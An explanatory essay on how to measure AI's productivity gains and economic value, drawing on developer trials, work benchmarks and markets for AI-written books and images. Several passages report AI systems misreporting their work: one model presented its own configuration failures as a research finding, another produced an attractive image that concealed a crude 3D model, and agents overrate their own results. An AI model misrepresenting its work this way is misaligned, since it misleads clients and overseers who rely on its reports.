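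METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result clearly differs from zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, even though METR paid $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. The lower rate probably also put some people off, since METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but a person twenty hours.

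A trial can miss a large effect if developers hold back tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI can't speed up, the trial will find no effect. Something similar may have happened on a smaller scale in 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

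Two more problems affected the second trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken them.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the gains. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, since people rarely turn down paid work over a tool that makes no difference. But it doesn't show that AI makes them faster, because they may just find the work more pleasant. The first trial showed that people can mistake more pleasant work for faster work.

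METR is considering several new designs. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding any back but might not represent their normal work. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Or it could assign each developer to work either with or without AI, instead of assigning task by task. This would also prevent withheld tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and small effects would be harder to detect.

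### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Records of what agents did offer a cheaper alternative to a trial. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each task, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. To measure the time people had actually spent, METR counted every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. It then divided the first figure by the second:

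time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent with AI

The factor ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

The study presents these figures as a soft upper bound on productivity gains. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. The model sometimes counted a task as successful when the person had given up and closed the session. Its estimates were also for a general engineer, though staff tend to do the tasks they are fastest at.

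Even with perfect time estimates, the factor would exaggerate the gain, because transcripts leave out meetings and other work that people do without the agent. Transcripts also include work that people took on only because an agent could do it. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, such work made up nearly half of the hours that the pull requests were estimated to take without AI.

### Which tasks should count

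Whether time savings translate into productivity depends on how a study weights different tasks. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests a day, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each type of task, the daily output becomes four documents and eight pull requests.

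The gain can be measured on the tasks that filled a workday before AI or on the tasks that fill one with AI. The old tasks took eight hours and now take six, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33. The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. This is the same choice as between the Laspeyres and Paasche baskets in a price index, with hours in place of prices.

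Uplift in value, the factor by which the day's output becomes more valuable, usually lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. That value then rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41. The uplift on old tasks is lower because it leaves out the benefit of shifting toward work that has become faster. The uplift on new tasks is higher because it is calculated as if the engineer would have done the same work at the old speed.

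With small changes in speed, the three measures stay close together. They move apart as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests 2 times as fast | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Pull requests 5 times as fast | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

New kinds of work can make them differ much more. The engineer in the first example might finish the old tasks in six hours and spend the other two on something that AI does 20 times faster, such as charts that nobody had thought worth making by hand. Without AI, that extra work would have taken 40 hours and the whole day's work 48, so the uplift on new tasks is 48 ÷ 8, or 6.

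The uplift on old tasks is still 1.33. The uplift in value depends on how useful the charts are. If they are only just more useful than the extra pull requests the engineer could have written instead, it is barely above 1.4. METR economist Tom Cunningham calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", meaning work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds far less value than you would infer from the time saved.

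A statement such as "AI makes half of my work four times as fast" can cause the same confusion. If "half" means half of an eight-hour day before AI, four hours of coding shrink to one, and the uplift is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6. If it means half of an eight-hour day with AI, four hours with an agent replace 16 hours by hand, and the uplift is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5. Transcripts can support only the second calculation, because they record what people do now that they have AI.

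METR's ranking of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work to maximize value. But the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. If people spend more time on tasks that AI doesn't help with, the ranking can reverse.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected value to increase less than speed, because AI leads people to take on less important tasks.

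Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two value estimates of ten or more. It could see public results of the work for only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of those invited by email responded, and people who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

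The weighting problem also affects estimates for whole economies. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that using Claude would raise total productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages. Claude cut the time for those tasks by 80%, which makes them five times as fast. The estimate is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.17.

METR points out that each "task" in this estimate is a broad group, such as preparing reports and letters. A person who asks Claude to turn source material into a memo may save 80% of the time on that memo, but this doesn't mean that all the other documents in the group have become five times as fast to write. If people have shifted toward the kinds of memo that Claude handles well, the speed-up in the observed requests could be large even though the gain in value is very small.

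Work that people do only because AI is cheap can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for Anthropic, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting all four years as time saved would imply a very large productivity gain, but Anthropic had not previously assigned anyone to the job. The fixes were therefore probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's other work, and more than the time the engineer spent supervising them. Narrowing that range would require knowing how much the errors had been costing Anthropic and its customers.

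## The cost of checking, correcting and missed errors

The cost of agents' work includes the time an engineer spends supervising them, the work of checking each item and correcting it if it's wrong, and the losses from errors that nobody notices. These costs can make an item that an agent produced for almost nothing less valuable than one that took a person all day.

### The net value of one item

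Suppose an item is good with probability p, and a good item is worth v. It costs g to make and c to check. The checker throws away the bad items he or she notices, but misses a share d of them, and each missed item causes a loss L. On average,

net value of one item = p·v − g − c − (1 − p)·d·L

The last term multiplies the chance that an item is bad by the chance that the checker misses it and by the resulting loss. In the invented figures below, v is 10, d is 0.2 and L is 20 throughout. The AI item takes longer to check because nobody on the staff wrote it.

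| | p | g | c | Net value if checked | Net value if released unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI item | 0.70 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Human item | 0.95 | 6 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| More reliable AI item | 0.90 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.9 |

For the AI item, the net value is 7 − 0.1 − 4 − 1.2 = 1.7. This is lower than the human item's net value, even though the AI item costs a sixtieth as much to make.

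Each percentage point of reliability adds 0.14 to the net value, because one more item in a hundred earns v and no longer risks the loss d·L. Cutting the production cost to zero would add only 0.1. The AI item's net value is negative if it is good less than 58% of the time, and exceeds the human item's if it is good more than 74% of the time.

Producing more items multiplies the net value but can't change its sign. A thousand items have a net value of 1,700 when p is 0.7 and −400 when p is 0.55, but an output count would be a thousand in both cases.

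Volume matters when human time is the limit and there is enough demand for every item. A human item uses 7 units of staff time, including the check, and an AI item uses 4. Before subtracting the cost of that time, a human item brings in 9.3, or 1.33 per unit of time, and an AI item brings in 5.7, or 1.43 per unit. A team with fixed hours would do slightly better with the AI item, even at a p of 0.7, but would lose that advantage if p fell to 0.67.

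The formula also assumes that the checker discards bad items. If a repair costs r and restores the full value, the formula gains the term (1 − p)·(1 − d)·(v − r). With these figures, the AI item then beats the human one whenever a repair costs less than 7, the cost of making and checking a human item, so a flawed draft is useful if fixing it costs less than starting again.

Checking is itself optional. It pays only if

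c < (1 − p)·(1 − d)·L

For the AI item, checking costs 4 and prevents an average loss of 4.8. At a p of 0.9, it prevents an average loss of only 1.6, so the firm is better off releasing the work unchecked. Checking stops being worthwhile once p rises above 0.75. The gain from better models can therefore speed up as they improve, because past that point the firm also saves the cost of checking.

The firm may stop checking too early if others bear part of the loss. Suppose the firm bears only 5 of the 20. When p is 0.7, it earns 2.6 per item with checking and 5.4 without, so it stops checking, even though this reduces the net value to everyone from 1.7 to 0.9. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe this problem theoretically for the economy as a whole.

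### How often AI work is good enough

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and has people grade the results. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee that the work meets, and 100% means Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

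In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. The two leaders are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, so a price index based on benchmark scores would treat them as the same product, even though Fable did much better at real work.

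A score of 82% doesn't mean that p is 0.82. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the October outputs if an employee had submitted them. By that standard p was close to zero, and the outputs were worth only what they saved in producing a finished version. The models may also have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

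Epoch removed one task, basic charting, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

Partial credit also hides how rarely AI models meet every requirement of an office task. The firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark of 91 tasks from multi-week projects. The model has to find what it needs among thousands of files, such as emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

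The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring p as a customer would. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which together took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

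The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than eight months later, about twice the rate of the next-best model. Success did not depend on how long a project had taken the professional, so human hours are a poor guide to whether an agent can do a project. Agents finished some long jobs in minutes and failed at some short ones, such as transcribing music.

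These projects also show that g isn't always close to zero. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Scale AI, which helped create the index, puts the median project at 11.5 hours of work and $200. At a 15.8% success rate, an agent would have to spend less than about $32 per attempt to produce an acceptable $200 project for less than its price, even if checking were free. Average spending may have been well below the $150 limit, and AI prices are falling fast, so this obstacle may not last long.

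GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, asks professionals to compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from many occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. At work, somebody has to write the brief and collect the files, and that effort belongs in g. OpenAI similarly says of GDPval that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports.

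### Errors that look like correct work

The share of bad items that a checker misses depends on how visible the errors are. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six models on 40 statistical coding tasks in Stata, R and Python. It compared a chatbot, which only writes the code, with an agent, which can also run the code, revise it and decide when to stop. The agent succeeded 97% of the time and the chatbot 84%. Most of the improvement came from letting the chatbot revise its script. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much, but each additional correct answer still cost only $0.02 to $1.13, far less than an economist's time.

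Galiani and colleagues distinguish loud failures, in which the script crashes or leaves out results, from silent ones, in which it runs but returns a wrong number. The agent removed nearly all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones, so most of the remaining failures were silent.

Suppose, for example, that 2.5 of the agent's 3 failures per hundred tasks are silent. The chatbot would then have had about 5 silent failures and 11 loud ones. A checker who notices every loud failure and half of the silent ones would miss 2.5 errors per hundred tasks with the chatbot and 1.25 with the agent. Failures would fall by four-fifths but missed errors by only half, so d would rise from 0.16 to 0.42. The table keeps d at 0.2 for the more reliable AI item, which may be too optimistic. With a d of 0.42, that item would net 4.1 instead of 4.5.

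*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 54 published papers, with about four results to reproduce in each. Claude Code got between 92% and 100% of the results right, depending on the programming language. It never failed to run the code, so all its mistakes were wrong answers from code that ran. OpenAI's Codex got only 40% to 69% right, partly because it often failed to run the code, which is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

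The study also shows that p depends on the size of the item. As in Kremer's O-ring theory, one wrong result makes the whole replication fail. In papers that used R, Claude Code got 92% of the individual results right but reproduced every result in only 75% of the papers. A firm that buys whole reports therefore needs a higher success rate on each step than a firm that buys single calculations.

Running an agent again doesn't necessarily expose a silent error. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each repair task and looked for tasks where an agent submitted a wrong repair every time, with no crash or other warning sign. On these tasks, an agent tended to repeat the same wrong repair because it misunderstood the problem the same way each time. On eight tasks, every model failed. The agents also often edited code that was already correct, so asking them to look for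 bugs can introduce new ones.

Agents sometimes present flawed work in a way that hides the errors. In a pilot experiment in Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important result about what the models could do, Hong and colleagues report. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. In the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The client would have had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

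The loss L is the least well measured term, partly because it varies so much. A wrong number in a draft that nobody uses costs nothing, but the same number in a loan decision might cost a bank more than it paid for all its reports that year.

### When people check and repair the work

An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) suggests that checking can sometimes make work worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, such as revising a report or analyzing a test of two web pages, either without AI or with one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Experienced people in the same field graded the work on a seven-point scale, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

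Access to AI helped. On tasks of analysis and writing, it raised the average grade from 3.52 to 4.34. Newer models also made people faster, cutting the time per task by about 8% for each year of progress. But better models did not lead to better work:

| Average grade, out of 7 | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 5 to 6 |
| Person using the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

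People improved drafts from weak models but made drafts from the strongest models worse. Merali suggests that people can improve only work that is not much better than their own. If so, a firm with a strong model might do better to have its staff accept or reject drafts instead of rewriting every one.

The result has limits. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, most participants came from an online recruitment site, and they used a plain chat window without the tools that agents now have. Experts reviewing work in their own field might do better. Paying people by the task also gave them a reason to finish quickly, though the bonus should have encouraged those with a strong model to leave a good draft alone.

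Merali also forecasts that language models will raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. The forecast multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), labor's share of their costs (57%) and an average productivity gain of 175%. It is based only on speed and doesn't subtract the time people later spend checking or repairing the work. If the productivity gain were converted to a logarithm, as in Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for Claude, the same inputs would give about 11%.

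"Workslop" is a recent name for AI output that looks polished but that colleagues have to repair, and those colleagues are often not the people who saved time by using AI. If an employee uses AI to write a project plan in ten minutes instead of seventy, but three colleagues each spend half an hour working out what it means, the employee saves an hour and the company loses half an hour overall. To know whether it has gained, a company needs to measure both the time writers save and the time recipients lose on the same documents. A survey of only one group would miss the effect on the other.

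Software teams have a similar division. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* summarizes a study by Feiyang Xu and others, which found that AI tools raised the output of less experienced contributors. Senior developers had 6.5% more code to review, and their own productivity fell by 19%. Code review can become a bottleneck in this way even if every change ends up correct.

Other problems appear later. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* also describes an analysis of more than 300,000 commits written by AI. Over 15% introduced at least one quality problem, and nearly a quarter of those problems were still in the code long afterward. Judging how much of this is due to AI would require the same rates for human commits. In 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, development sped up a great deal at first and then slowed again, but the code stayed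 more complex and kept triggering more automated warnings. A trial that lasted only the first month or two would have recorded the faster development but missed most of these lasting problems.

Code churn, one attempt to measure rework, is usually the share of new code that developers change or delete within a few weeks. If an agent writes 1,000 lines and then rewrites 300 of them, the rework raises the count of lines written by 30%, to 1,300, although the program still contains only 1,000.

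Churn is also hard to interpret. A team that releases a rough version and improves it after hearing from users will have high churn, and so will one that keeps repairing an agent's mistakes. Companies that sell tools for monitoring developers publish many of the available figures. They define churn differently, their customers are not a random sample of software teams, and they have a commercial interest in showing that code needs monitoring. Their figures are better for following one team over time than for estimating what AI costs the industry.

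### Cheaper checks and more reliable agents

All of these costs can change. If automated tests cut the cost of checking the first AI item from 4 to 1, its net value would rise from 1.7 to 4.7, slightly more than if p had risen to 0.9. Software is well suited to automated testing because a computer can run thousands of tests for very little money. But tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may write tests that confirm its misunderstanding.

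AI reviewers can check work that has no automated test. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrate their own work, so it added a separate agent that inspects each result as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. This critic improved results on the Remote Labor Index.

The same organization had less success when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on earlier models and then tried it on two newer ones:

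| | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Largest possible share of the judge's acceptances that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the newer ones were. The Center for AI Safety thinks this is because judging a project requires operating professional software, which the agents doing the projects are also bad at. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval is closer to human judgment. It agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

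Such a judge would be much more useful with a more reliable agent. The judge accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failed projects. If 90% of an agent's work were good, and the judge accepted all the good work and 12% of the rest, about 99% of what it accepted would be good. AI review therefore works worst on tasks that agents usually fail, where a firm needs it most.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad items will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same items. The eight repairs that every model got wrong suggest that AI reviewers make some of the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Models may also be biased judges. Hong found that in Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better work by people.

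Reliability is rising too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index increased more than sixfold in under eight months. Some of the remaining errors are not the agents' fault. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex repeat a published social science study 20 times each. The errors that persisted came mainly from four choices about the data that neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned, such as how to treat people who had not stated their income. The agents had to guess because they did not have the original study's code, which settled all four. Some other mismatches came from inconsistencies in the published figures. A firm could therefore raise p by giving its agents better instructions, although someone has to spend time writing them.

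Progress has been slower on work where nobody knows the answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement after using thousands of dollars of computing time. The subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning to anyone who relies on an agent's own account of its success.

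Over time, cheap AI work may also make good checkers scarcer. Transformer points out that junior lawyers learn by spending years drafting memos, the kind of routine task that AI now does well. A firm that stops giving this work to beginners saves money immediately but may later have fewer people who can tell a good memo from a bad one.

A firm can estimate how reliable its agents are without checking everything. Suppose it checks a random 100 of 1,000 items, at a cost of 400 instead of 4,000, and finds 8 bad ones. If its checker misses a fifth of bad items, the share of good items, p, is probably about 0.9 and very likely between 0.81 and 0.95. With the figures in the first table, the firm should release the rest unchecked, because even 0.81 is above 0.75. The estimate of p would be too high if the checker missed far more than a fifth of the errors, and the only way to find out is to plant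 known errors among the items and count how many it catches.

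## When readers' attention or the number of places is fixed

An item can pass every check and still be worth little. The formula for net value treats v, the worth of a good item, as constant, but v can fall as the number of items grows. This may be one reason so few people used the extra apps in the app stores. Books, images, job applications and scientific papers are easier to study, because researchers can see how readers, buyers and employers responded to a sudden increase in supply.

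### Three times as many books

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in 2020 and 2021, and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. To find out what readers gained, Reimers and Waldfogel randomly sampled about 330,000 of the ten million ebooks released between 2020 and 2025 (*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, 2026). They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,000 of the sampled books through an AI detector and classified a book as an AI book if the detector found any AI text. Almost none of the books released before 2023 were AI books, compared with 53% of those released in 2025.

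The growth in releases gives a rough check on the detector. If people had written as many books in 2025 as in 2022, and AI had accounted for the rest, 58% of the books released in 2025 would have been AI books.

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they measured use by how many readers had rated each one. In separate data from 2017 to 2022, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales reached 0.6 about seven months after publication. Older books have had more time to collect ratings, so they counted the ratings twice in early 2026, two months apart, and calculated how fast ratings grow at each age. They used these growth rates to estimate how many ratings each book would have at age six. For example, if books typically have twice as many ratings at age six as at age one, a one-year-old book with 50 ratings counts as having 100. This method assumes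 that new books will collect ratings as earlier ones did, which may not be true of AI books.

AI books had 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Much of the gap comes from who uses AI, since authors who had been less successful before 2023 were more likely to use it. In a second sample, which followed individual authors, AI books released in 2025 had 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only 29% fewer than the same author's books without AI.

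### The case for more attempts

Average use therefore fell as releases tripled. But as with the new apps, the number of successes may have risen. The best argument for volume is that nobody knows in advance which books will succeed, so more attempts produce more successes, and readers can ignore the failures. Waldfogel earlier found something similar in music, where cheap digital production brought in many artists whose success no one had predicted.

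How much the extra attempts help depends on their average quality and how much it varies. Suppose people write 100,000 books a month and AI adds 200,000, which is close to the real figures. Assume also that quality follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average human book, and that AI books are half a standard deviation worse on average. In the last row, the quality of AI books also varies 30% less.

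| | Books per month | Better than +1 | Better than +2 | Better than +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human books | 100,000 | 15,900 | 2,280 | 135 |
| AI books, equally varied | 200,000 | 13,400 | 1,240 | 47 |
| AI books, less varied | 200,000 | 3,200 | 36 | 0 |

If AI books are as varied as human ones, they raise the number of very good books (better than +2) by more than half and the number of outstanding ones by a third. If they are less varied, they raise the number of fairly good books by a fifth and add almost no better ones. Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise the second possibility in their podcast episode *The Economics of Book Slop*. They suspect that AI makes it easier to write a passable book but also makes books more typical, so few become hits.

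The evidence so far lies between the two cases. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books in each category and month by use, then compared categories with fast and slow growth in releases. Among the top 200 books, faster growth made no detectable difference. Below rank 600, a 10% increase in releases was associated with about 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank. AI thus seems to have added many modestly successful books without detectably improving the top of the list, although more AI books reached high levels of use in 2025 than in earlier years.

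Some books with a lot of AI text do become hits. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the daily sales of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and ran their full text through the same detector. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles and 10% of the top 5% by sales. The most successful of these books sold 80,431 copies in its first year and earned $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

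Large numbers of attempts can also fail. Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, describes a man who has listed 445 books written entirely by ChatGPT, some of which have never sold a copy. He tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

### Seven percent more for readers

Counting successes doesn't show where their readers came from. Someone who spends the weekend with an AI romance has less time for other books, so readers gain only to the extent that they prefer it to what they would otherwise have done. To estimate that gain, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit model, a standard model of how people choose among many similar products. In this model, the consumer surplus from a set of books is proportional to

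ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1 − λ)))^(1 − λ)]

Here δ is a book's average appeal, which the economists infer from its share of total use, and the sum includes every book on offer. The 1 stands for the option of reading none of them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how closely books compete. When λ is near 1, almost everyone who reads a new book would otherwise have read another book, and when it is near 0, most would have done something else.

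Each book's term in the sum is proportional to its share of use. Removing the AI books therefore shrinks the sum by a, their combined share. As long as new ebooks take up only a small part of the market, the gain from having AI books is close to

growth factor of surplus ≈ [1 ÷ (1 − a)]^(1 − λ)

Reimers and Waldfogel set λ to 0.443, an estimate from their own earlier work. The third row of the table is not in their paper. It gives the values of a that their results imply:

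| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ebooks | 1.76 million | 1.84 million | 3.08 million |
| AI books, share of new titles | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| AI books, implied share of use | 0.8% | 6% | 12% |
| Increase in consumer surplus | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

In 2025, AI more than doubled the number of new books available but raised the surplus from them by about 7%. The gain would be 10% with λ at 0.25 and 3% with λ at 0.75. No value of λ would bring it close to the growth in titles, because AI books accounted for only 12% of use.

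The estimate has fallen a long way since the first version of the paper. In January 2026, before using AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that language models could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from May, gives figures based on comparing the books of 2020–22 with those of 2023–25. If the number of books had stayed the same, the drop in quality would have reduced surplus by 13%. With the actual rise in releases, surplus instead grew by about 5%, and a full tripling of releases would raise the gain to about 10%.

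The 7% comes from a revision that uses AI detection to identify AI books and compares each year's books with and without them. The latest version is retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*. In its abstract, Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage and write that AI books raised surplus "only modestly".

Even 7% may be too high. The model treats every book as distinct, so a near-copy that takes half of the original's readers counts as a gain. It also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books. But AI books are improving. Their ratings disadvantage shrank each year, and their implied share of use doubled between 2024 and 2025.

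### Less revenue per book

Readers can gain while authors lose. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, but quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. Both figures overstate the market's growth because the sample contains no books published before 2023, so the first quarter covers only new releases, while the last covers three years of releases.

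Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book from pre-orders and the first 90 days fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the addition of AI books can't be the only reason the overall average fell. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. AI had reached that genre later than the others, and to a lesser extent.

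One would expect this pattern if AI books take readers from other books, but it doesn't prove that they do, because genres differ in many ways. Competition from AI books could also explain why books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, in which authors compete for the same subscribers.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before 2023 were releasing more books than before. The two results are compatible, since an author can publish more and earn less from each book. Most of the revenue they lose goes to other authors, so the loss is weak evidence of whether society gained. But if human authors eventually write less because of it, readers will lose books they would have preferred.

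### More images and more sales

In the market for stock images, which businesses and journalists license for websites and articles, AI raised total sales more clearly. In December 2022, a large platform announced that it would accept AI images if artists labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The platform kept AI images out of markets for pictures of brand-name products because of legal concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the brand-name markets as a control group, subtracting the change in their production and sales from the change in the markets open to AI. The platform charges the same price for every image, so price changes could not distort the comparison.

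A more recent version, which Goldberg (2026) presented in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, shows larger growth in sales:

| Estimated effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that artists made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Sales grew by less than the number of images, so the average image sold less often. Still, the growth means that demand was not fixed. Buyers of stock images like pictures that nobody has used yet, so a new image may be worth more to them than another romance novel is to a reader who already has plenty to read. Some of the extra sales may also have come from competing platforms, in which case the gain to this platform would be larger than the gain to all buyers.

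In the 2026 version of the study, average quality rose by 10%. Quality is inferred from how well images with similar content sell. It rose by 2% even for images made without AI, probably because weaker artists left. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%.

The effect on variety is harder to judge. Goldberg and Lam used software to map the images so that similar ones were close together, and they measured variety by how widely each month's images were spread. By this measure, variety rose in the 2025 version of the study. The 2026 version adds that the AI images are heavily concentrated in a few parts of the map, which may limit their value. Suppose a buyer who wants a picture of a gas station can choose from ten different photographs, and artists add a hundred nearly identical AI images of a futuristic gas station. There are now eleven times as many images, and they are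 more spread out, but the buyer has gained about one new option.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found a related pattern in books. They measured how much of each book consists of phrases that appear in only a few earlier books and nowhere in a large collection of web text. The share was 45% in the fifty best-selling AI books and 38% in the fifty best-selling books with no AI text. It averaged 19% in 200 award-winning novels. This suggests that successful AI books rely more on language that readers could already find elsewhere, though it doesn't establish copying.

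### When one applicant's gain is another's loss

A good new book can benefit its readers without taking anything from the readers of other books, but a person who gets a job, a research grant or a place on a conference program keeps someone else from getting it.

Suppose 100 researchers each submit one proposal for ten equal grants, and all the proposals are equally good. Each researcher can expect 0.1 grants. If one of them uses AI to submit five proposals, their expected number rises to 5 × 10 ÷ 104, or about 0.48, and the gain comes entirely from the other 99. If everyone then submits five, each researcher can again expect 0.1 grants, but the reviewers have 500 proposals to read instead of 100. No researcher has an incentive to cut back alone, because going back to one proposal would lower their expected number to about 0.02.

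Additional applications can still be valuable if they lead to better choices. AI might help an excellent researcher who writes poor English win a grant that would otherwise have gone to a weaker project. The many-attempts argument also applies here if reviewers can recognize the best proposals, which is harder when proposals take little effort to write.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an activity can signal ability if it takes able people less effort than others. Suppose a good programmer takes one hour to tailor a job application to the employer's needs, and a poor one takes three, having to work out what the job involves first. Both value their time at $30 an hour, and sending a tailored application is worth an average of $60 to each in better prospects. The good programmer writes one because it takes only $30 worth of time, but the poor programmer doesn't because it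 would take $90 worth. The employer can therefore tell them apart without testing either. Once AI can write the application in a minute, both send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart this way.

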